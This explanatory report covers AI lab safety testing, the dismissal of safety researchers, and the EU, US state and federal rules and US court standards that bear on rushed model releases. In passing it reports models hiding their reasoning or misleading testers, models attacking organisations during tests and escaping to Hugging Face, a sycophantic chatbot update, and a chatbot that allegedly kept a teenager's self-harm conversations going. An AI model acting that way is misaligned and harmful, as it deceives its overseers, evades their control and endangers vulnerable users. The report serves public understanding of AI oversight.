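Two years ago, agreements not to criticise the company were a bigger obstacle for OpenAI staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign a lifelong one, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to AIWI, it dropped non-disparagement terms from future contracts and released former employees from existing ones, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise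 them. Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against people raising safety concerns.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They asked labs to stop using non-disparagement terms to block criticism about risk, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked labs not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

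OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It also pointed to its anonymous hotline and the board's safety committee. Neither addresses the request about publication, and under OpenAI's current policy, leaking to the media is still misconduct. The company has a legitimate reason for this, since a document about a model's dangerous abilities could help attackers or competitors. But it means that someone who has exhausted the internal routes can describe her concern publicly only in general terms, which makes it hard for readers to check.

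In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC, alleging that the company's agreements discouraged staff from taking concerns to regulators, for example by requiring them to get the company's consent first. OpenAI now states that employees are always free to go to government agencies. On paper, this resolves the main grievance, whatever its earlier agreements required.

### The dismissals of 2026

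In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the planned launch of an "adult mode" and raising child-safety concerns. The company told the Wall Street Journal that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that retaliation would be hard for anyone to prove. Outsiders also can't infer it from the timing alone, because a safety executive objects to launches as part of her job, so any dismissal may come soon after an objection.

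The better-known case came at the start of October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni wanted labs to avoid designs that would make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Korbak also wanted METR to have more access while it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Wang had signed a letter calling for slower AI development. None of the three was asking for a longer test of a particular model.

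According to the published account, the researchers raised much of this internally. Balesni shared a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, in an OpenAI chat channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist. Balesni then wrote a similar proposal and discussed it with a board member. He says he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the attack.

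On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later the company fired all three in simultaneous meetings. They deny giving confidential information to anyone outside, and Greenblatt denies leaking it to The Information, according to Hindustan Times.

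The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had done wrong. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety groups, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

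OpenAI's stated reason is that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter, but did not say what it was. They denied that the decision was about raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never fired anyone for that.

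In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin thinks the explanations were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed between three people whom OpenAI fired at the same hour. That is suspicious but not conclusive, since three people can break different rules, and a single leak investigation would explain why the company dismissed them together. OpenAI's January policy also lists using unapproved communication channels as misconduct, so the Signal messages may have been a real breach, although the company says they were not the only reason. But OpenAI is also asking the public to accept a more serious accusation that it won't describe. It may be protecting trade secrets or the researchers' privacy, but nobody outside the company can check the accusation.

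Either way, the dismissals may discourage others from raising concerns. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* reports that the researchers wrote that terminations "executed and communicated so abruptly" were chilling OpenAI's open culture. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because the staff can't see those grounds either. OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing clear rules on how employees may talk to outside evaluators, which Korbak has asked for.

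*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the firings expose the risk of relying on labs to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living, so he is not neutral. But the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September relies on internal controls, which work badly if staff are afraid to report that a control has failed.

### What departures prove

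Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The team worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Leike said it had been "struggling for compute" although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. His complaint about computing power is more useful evidence than his remark about culture because it could be checked against OpenAI's records. But it concerns long-term research and doesn't show how long anyone tested GPT-4o, which launched the same week.

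Kokotajlo later estimated that about 14 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI at OpenAI had left. He told Fortune that they had not coordinated and were "individually giving up", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. Independent decisions by that many specialists are harder to dismiss than one resignation. But Kokotajlo didn't give each person's reasons, and some may have left for better jobs or because Leike had gone. The views of the 16 or so who stayed are missing from the public record. They may have been satisfied or thought they could do more good inside.

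Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him days earlier. He had also worked at OpenAI and criticized both companies, which suggests that discontent is not limited to OpenAI's staff. His main objection was to the race to build more powerful systems, and even six months of testing for every model would not necessarily address that objection.

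David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI bears more directly on launches, because he had overseen the safety reports for many of them. He wrote that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it moved from one launch to the next, The Indian Express reported. This is informed testimony about a pattern, but to show that a particular launch was rushed, he would need to say which tests staff had left unfinished, and confidentiality may prevent that.

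People who give up money or a career to criticise an employer are probably sincere, but they can still be wrong about how dangerous a model is. People who leave are also more likely to disagree with management than those who stay, so outsiders can learn little about the average tester's view from ten critical former employees. An anonymous survey asking everyone who worked on a launch whether they had enough time would be better evidence. A lab could run one in an afternoon and publish the result in the system card.

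In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition calling on the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. If she is right, the signers are a sizeable minority. The petition is only a rough measure of unease among staff, because people who didn't sign may have disagreed, not seen it or worried about their jobs.

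### Have objections changed a launch?

No lab has publicly identified a launch that it delayed because an employee used a formal reporting channel. Such a delay could easily stay private, since a manager who agrees to two more weeks of testing has no reason to announce it. Public evidence therefore overrepresents objections that failed to change a launch date.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update is the clearest example of a release that went ahead despite a warning from testers, though the changes OpenAI promised afterwards may have given later testers more influence. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of staff findings stopping a release, but OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone had to argue against managers who wanted to go ahead.

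Staff have had more visible success when their complaints became public. OpenAI withdrew its non-disparagement terms within weeks of press coverage in 2024. Amodei and Altman endorsed slower frontier development in the days after Coxon's resignation, although the Hugging Face attack had already put them under pressure. Wiblin thinks such criticism works partly because labs fear losing the people they need to build their models. If so, a senior researcher whom competitors want to hire has far more influence than a contractor hired for a few weeks of red-teaming.

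In November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Its more than two dozen sources described models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations in tests. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Neither company committed to holding back a particular model. Anthropic added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is true, but its staff could reasonably reply that doing so at least keeps customers from using it.

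## What does the law require before a release?

No law in force in the European Union or the United States sets a minimum number of days for testing a model before release. The closest thing is a period of 20 business days, which the EU's voluntary code of practice gives as an example. American states that regulate frontier models mostly require developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them, and the federal government relies on cooperation. A launch after a few days of testing can be illegal only if the tests were poor, the lab broke its own rules, or it misdescribed what it had done.

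### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly meaning models that match the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned, in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

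Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires these developers to evaluate their models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks. The article doesn't specify how long any of this should take.

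The "state of the art" requirement could rule out weak testing that a minimum number of days would allow, but it is hard to apply because good tests go out of date quickly.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. GPT-4o and o3, the two models whose launches insiders most often call rushed, both came out before that date.

### What the code asks for

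*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can meet these duties. Testing teams must have "time to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse the model evaluations", as appropriate for the risk and for how new the method is. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

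The code introduces the 20 days with "for example", so they are a guide and not a minimum. A lab could argue that a familiar automated test needs less time, and a regulator could argue that a new one needs more. The period also includes designing and debugging the tests, and the code doesn't require it to begin when testers receive a near-final model. A lab that spent 15 days preparing its tests and only five running them could therefore claim to have followed the example. Labs also don't have to repeat earlier assessments that are still valid for the new model.

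The guide applies to a lab's own testers as well as to outsiders, although critics nearly always use it to judge outsiders' access.

Labs that sign must test for four risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- large-scale cyberattacks
- people losing control of the model
- harmful manipulation of large groups or of important decision-makers

Labs also have to look for other systemic risks, and the code mentions public mental health as one to consider. So a lab can't ignore its model's effect on vulnerable users, but it has more freedom to decide that this is not a systemic risk.

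Independent outside evaluators must also assess the model, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the lab has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, so a new flagship would seldom qualify. The second covers a lab that looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. That lab must treat the missing evaluation as a source of extra uncertainty when it decides whether to launch. Evaluators count as independent only if they don't depend on the lab financially, so a red-teaming firm that earns most of its income from that lab might not qualify.

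The code also requires a lab to approve its safety framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, and to finish a full risk assessment before the release. The lab may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it wrote itself, with a margin for error. It must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the day of release.

The report must explain why the lab thinks the risks are acceptable and how it reached its decision. It must include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe the access and resources that testers had. The code lists time among those resources, so the AI Office should be receiving the figures on internal testing time that labs don't publish. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce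 systemic risks.

A lab may also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version and the AI Office thinks the lab is acting in good faith. The interim version must give the reasons for going ahead but need not include the full test results, so the AI Office might not see those results until three weeks after the launch. Even when the full report arrives on time, the lab doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to read or approve it before launching.

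### What signing changes

Signing the code gives a lab a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, but doesn't change its legal duties. A lab that doesn't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

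Following the code doesn't prove compliance with the law, as Samwald and colleagues state, and departing from it is not automatically an offence. For example, Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched a month after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Three days is far below 20, but the code asks for time appropriate to each risk and method, and OpenAI could reply that other evaluators covered the main risks or that Apollo was reusing existing tests. To find a breach, the Commission would have to show that the whole evaluation was inadequate. Apollo's view that its results were weak evidence would support that conclusion but not prove it.

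### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself if they aren't sufficient, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, it can also fine a developer whose safety measures are inadequate up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

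The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August; these are not findings that anyone broke the law. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates them to the 29th, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to the 24th. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. According to Mondaq's more detailed account, more than 30 companies received a separate set about copyright and training data, though some reports suggest those companies had to explain their safety measures.

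In October the AI Office opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic after their models attacked other organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported this, citing Euronews, and noted that lawyers disputed whether the act applied. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

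Different parts of the act's text support each side. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", which favours the Commission. But the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which favours the companies. If the companies are right, the law covers the tests a lab must complete before a launch but not any damage those tests may cause.

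Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that companies under competitive pressure might well put products on the market without testing them enough, according to cash.ch. She did not name a specific launch. Arab48 reports that she has also spoken of guiding companies, with advice from a panel of 60 scientific experts, on how to evaluate their models and how long that takes. Such guidance could make the 20 days more important in practice, even if the law stayed the same.

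### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. In it, they must explain how they test for catastrophic risks, how they use the results in release decisions, and how they use outside evaluators. The state doesn't prescribe these practices or how long testing must last, so a company could comply on timing by writing that it tests each model for as long as it considers necessary.

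SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A delay in publishing like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro or xAI's with Grok 4 could now break the law. Google's argument that its first version was experimental might not work, because SB 53 covers making a model available to others, except for developing or evaluating it.

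The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it. Large developers may not mislead the public about whether they followed their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A lab that claimed six weeks of testing for biological risks after doing six days would probably not be exempt. A vague claim of "extensive testing" would be harder to challenge.

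California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious it is. Nobody else can sue under the act, except under its whistleblower provisions, so an injured user would have to rely on general law.

The duty to follow a published framework is the part of SB 53 most likely to matter in a dispute about a rushed launch. An early dispute concerned what OpenAI had promised rather than whether its model was safe enough. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with High cyber abilities. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but read it as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously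 over long periods.

As a side effect, SB 53 gives labs a reason not to promise a minimum testing time. A lab that promises ten working days of testing risks a penalty if it stops after nine, and it can avoid that risk by promising nothing about time. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's sets a minimum. But the act does make the lack of a promise visible, and a lab can't publish a strict rule to impress customers and then quietly ignore it.

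New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which might have let the state argue that a badly tested model should not have been released. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law much closer to California's. Large developers must publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, but the law does not set a testing period. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

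### Audits

Neither state requires an outsider to check that a lab did the testing it promised. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a lab's records could compare its framework with the dates of its testing and find out whether staff had skipped a step, which reporters and former employees can rarely prove. But an audit covers work already done, possibly after several launches, so it could give testers more time before a launch only by making managers more careful.

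The 2025 versions of two California bills dealt with AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. That could encourage labs to accept stricter testing than the law requires, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out any audit that state law required, and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill specified how long a lab must test a model.

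### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days of access to models with advanced cyber abilities. Federal agencies had 60 days to design the scheme. Participating developers help the government choose the "trusted partners" who get access after the government.

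The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The wait is voluntary, because the order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. An earlier draft set a period of 90 days. Trump walked away from that draft in May, according to Tom's Hardware. A legal summary published by Mondaq (2026) describes the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

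Mondaq also suggests that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refused could attract government scrutiny and damage its reputation. This is plausible for companies that want federal contracts. Most of the leading labs had already agreed to government testing of their models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements in 2024 with the government's AI testing centre, now called CAISI, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so before the order. On the day of the order, OpenAI called for CAISI testing to be mandatory before the most powerful models are released. The Decoder thought OpenAI was motivated by both real concern and business interest, since large, rich companies would find a compulsory review easier to handle.

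A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the scheme was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government still hadn't published it in September. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that a coalition from the left and right wanted it made public and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The government has good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since a lab could train a model to pass them or an attacker could learn from them. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on how long the government keeps a model or what happens if it finds a problem. Without those rules, outsiders can't tell how much time the government had with a model when a lab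 says it cooperated.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

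The accord could help settle disputes about testing if the auditors published what they found. A company that broke its public promise would mainly risk embarrassment, though the promise may also matter if customers or investors relied on it. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo, but the appointment doesn't make the accord law.

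### The rules compared

The table covers the main rules that are in force or take effect by January 2027.

| Instrument | Status | Whom it covers | What testing it calls for | Time stated | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Developers of models with systemic risk | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial tests | None | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
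| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | Signatories | Four named risks and any others the lab identifies | 20 business days or more, as an example | AI Office; outside evaluators test most new flagships | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Large frontier developers | Whatever the lab's framework promises on catastrophic risk | None | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
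| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Whatever the lab's framework promises | None | Attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Developers of models with advanced cyber abilities | Government tests of cyber abilities | Up to 30 days | National Security Agency and others | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies | No specific test reported | None reported | External auditors and board committees | None |

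### A launch after five days of testing

Suppose a large American lab releases a new flagship model in California and the EU on Monday 14 December 2026. Its staff tested the final version from Monday to Friday the week before, using existing automated tests. No outside evaluator saw the model. The lab has signed the EU code, and its framework sets no minimum testing time. On the day of release, it publishes an accurate report that mentions the five days of testing.

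The launch probably broke no American rule, because the lab followed its framework, published its report on time and told the truth. The lab could also have legally declined to show the model to the federal government.

The lab's position is weaker in Europe. It could defend the five days by saying that its staff had spent months building the tests, which the code counts as part of the work. It would struggle to explain the lack of outside evaluators, because the new model is more capable than its predecessor and so doesn't qualify as "similarly safe or safer". The lab departed from the code unless it had searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable. The Commission could then ask how else the lab had met its duties under Article 55. If the old tests were so easy that they couldn't measure what the new model could do, the lab may have broken the AI Act as well.

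Small differences in the facts would change the result in California. If the framework had promised ten working days of testing, the lab would have broken SB 53 by stopping after five. If the lab's report had claimed three weeks of testing for biological risks, that would probably count as a misleading statement. If the missing tests had concerned sycophancy, the act would probably not apply. A lab that tested its model for a year but published the report a week late would have broken the law.

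## What must be proved in court to show that testing was rushed?

Under American law, testing an AI model too quickly is not a wrong in itself. Someone who sues over it has to show that the short testing was part of a recognised legal wrong, such as carelessness that caused an injury or a false claim about safety. At least eight lawsuits accuse OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing. By early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided whether any model had been released without such testing.

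### Where rushing fits into the law

Most of the injury suits are in California, where plaintiffs can choose among several legal claims. Evidence that testing was rushed supports some of these claims much more than others.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove in California | How rushed testing could help |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of reasonable care and broke it, and this was a substantial factor in causing harm | As evidence that the company was careless |
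| Defective design (strict liability) | The design was defective and was a substantial factor in harming someone who used the product in a foreseeable way | Very little, since a defect doesn't depend on how the company behaved |
| Failure to warn (strict liability) | The company gave no adequate warning of a substantial danger that was known or knowable, that ordinary users would not recognise, and that caused harm | By showing what the company learned |
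| Deception (fraud) | The company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement, meant people to rely on it, and harmed someone who reasonably did | By showing a gap between claimed and actual testing |
| Unfair competition | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public, and cost the plaintiff money or property | By showing a broken testing law or a misleading claim about testing |

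Negligence best fits a complaint about rushed testing, because the jury has to judge what a reasonably careful company would have done. Under strict liability, the jury instead judges whether the product was defective, regardless of how long the company tested it.

In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. For the second test, the state's Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. A company that did very little testing may have little evidence to offer.

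OpenAI disputes that these rules apply to it. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that ChatGPT isn't a product and so can't be a defective one. If courts agreed, plaintiffs would have to rely more on negligence, and how the company tested its models would matter more.

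### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their son Adam. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would decide whether OpenAI and Altman had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

The family's law firm, Edelson PC, set out the accusation in more detail in an amended complaint on 22 October. The Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o later in 2024. When Altman learned that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May, he allegedly moved the launch to 13 May, cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. They also claim that the hurry led OpenAI to write contradictory rules for the model's behaviour.

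Some of this comes from press coverage. The complaint attributes the one-week figure to "reports", and its remark about the launch party comes from an unnamed employee. The Raines have also sued up to ten unidentified employees for allegedly authorising the shortened tests, so they evidently don't yet know who made some of the decisions.

Their amended complaint also claims that OpenAI deliberately weakened ChatGPT's safeguards, a theory that does not fit easily with their first. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content about self-harm. According to the Raines, OpenAI dropped that rule five days before GPT-4o's launch and told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed their mental health. They say it loosened the rules again in February 2025, two months before Adam died. By October, the family was calling the deliberate removal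 of the refusal rule "the real problem".

Plaintiffs may argue both that OpenAI hurried and missed a fault and that it knowingly chose to keep such conversations going, but the two theories need different evidence. For the first, the family has to show what better testing would have found. Under the second, OpenAI's managers might have made the same choice even after six months of tests. A test in May 2024 also couldn't have examined instructions that OpenAI wrote in February 2025.

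OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that he had risk factors before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product, as quoted by TechSpot. OpenAI's terms prohibited users from seeking advice on suicide or self-harm. Edelson replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

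The misuse argument is weaker than the causation argument. In California, a manufacturer must account for misuse it could reasonably foresee. OpenAI foresaw conversations about suicide, because it had written instructions for them. A jury could still reduce the damages if it found Adam partly at fault.

OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that Adam Raine's family had quoted selectively from his chats. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, and in December 2025 it added that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed. The public has therefore seen both sides' summaries, but may not have seen enough of the chats to judge which is fairer.

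The case has moved slowly. On 3 February 2026 a judge grouped it with 11 others against OpenAI, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) also paused the cases until a judge was assigned to manage all of them, and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. The judge decided only that it made sense to handle the cases together. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) went further and described the grouping as a sign that suits over AI harms had become large-scale product litigation, which is true of their number.

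### The chain from a short test to an injury

To win on the claim that OpenAI rushed its testing, the Raines would have to prove four steps connecting the missing tests to Adam's death.

1. A reasonable developer would have tested more.
2. The extra tests would have found the fault.
3. The developer would have fixed it.
4. The fix would have prevented the injury.

The family could support the first step with expert witnesses, OpenAI's own rules and the practice of other labs. OpenAI could reply that there was no agreed standard for testing chatbots in May 2024. Following common practice isn't a complete defence, because a jury can decide that a whole industry was careless.

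It also matters which tests OpenAI shortened. The one-week schedule helps the Raines only if it cut short tests of how GPT-4o behaved with vulnerable users, or kept staff from creating such tests. Much of the published criticism of the model's launch concerns the Preparedness team, which the complaint itself describes as evaluating catastrophic risks. With another month, that team might have assessed the risk of biological weapons better and still found nothing about how ChatGPT talks to a suicidal teenager.

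They have better evidence for the second step. In August 2025 OpenAI published results showing that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm tests that used single prompts, but 73.5% on tests that used conversations with several turns. If GPT-4o had also failed 26.5% of such conversations in May 2024, ten independent test conversations would have had about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. OpenAI could have run ten conversations in an afternoon, so the result is much stronger evidence that the testing was too weak than that it was too short.

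OpenAI could object that the 2025 tests used especially difficult conversations or a later version of GPT-4o. The Raines' use of OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" has a similar version problem. The admission concerned an update that the company began to release on 24 April 2025, after Adam had died on 11 April. That update can't have harmed him, but the admission may help to show a wider problem with how OpenAI tested for sycophancy.

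The third step may be the hardest, partly because of the family's own evidence. The Raines say that OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nothing ended the conversations. If a company doesn't act on warnings about a real user, a jury may doubt that it would have acted on a test result. But failing to respond to the flags could itself be negligent, and the family could then win without proving anything about the week in May 2024.

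The fourth step is to show that a safer ChatGPT would have changed what happened to Adam. The company's conduct need not be the only or main cause, but under California's standard jury instructions, it generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. OpenAI uses its claims about Adam's history to dispute this step. California courts have also often treated suicide as breaking the causal link to an earlier careless act, unless that act produced an impulse the person couldn't control.

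A plaintiff can have a good argument at every step and still lose. If each of the four steps were 80% likely and independent of the others, all four together would be only about 41% likely. Each would have to be about 84% likely for the combined likelihood to reach 50%. Jurors don't calculate like this, and the steps are not independent, but the example shows why a shocking fact about testing may not win an injury case.

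### How sure a court must be

Plaintiffs must meet a higher standard as a case proceeds. At the start, a defendant can argue that the complaint would not justify a remedy even if everything in it were true. The judge then decides whether the case should continue by assuming that the factual allegations are true. So a judge who lets the Raines' claims go ahead at this stage will not have found that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for a week.

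Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that a judge let most of the claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, proceed in a suit over another teenager's suicide. The ruling helps later plaintiffs with their legal arguments, but it is not evidence about how anyone tested a chatbot.

Before trial, either side can ask for summary judgment, and the plaintiff must then have enough evidence for a reasonable jury to decide in her favour. Cases built on press reports often fail at this stage.

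At trial, the plaintiff usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. In a California civil case, nine of 12 jurors are enough for a verdict. A jury could therefore find that OpenAI had probably been careless and still have considerable doubt.

To win punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, a plaintiff has to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, which means showing that it was highly probable. If she seeks them from a company for an employee's conduct, she also has to show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct, approved it or knowingly disregarded the danger.

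That is why the allegation that Altman personally overruled his safety staff matters. If a junior manager had shortened the tests, OpenAI might still have to compensate the family, but probably wouldn't face punitive damages for it. A dated message in which Altman refused a request for more time would be far better evidence than a newspaper's account of such a message.

### Anonymous sources and the hearsay rule

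Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof that its content is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because the other side can't question the person who made the statement. A newspaper quotation from an unnamed employee contains two layers of hearsay, the employee's statement to the reporter and the reporter's printed account of it, and the plaintiff needs an exception for each.

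A company's own statements can be used against it, but California applies this hearsay exception narrowly to employees, who usually need authority to speak for the company on the subject. Federal courts also accept statements that employees made about their own work while employed. Both rules are hard to use when the employee is unidentified, and California's shield law protects reporters from contempt if they refuse to name a source.

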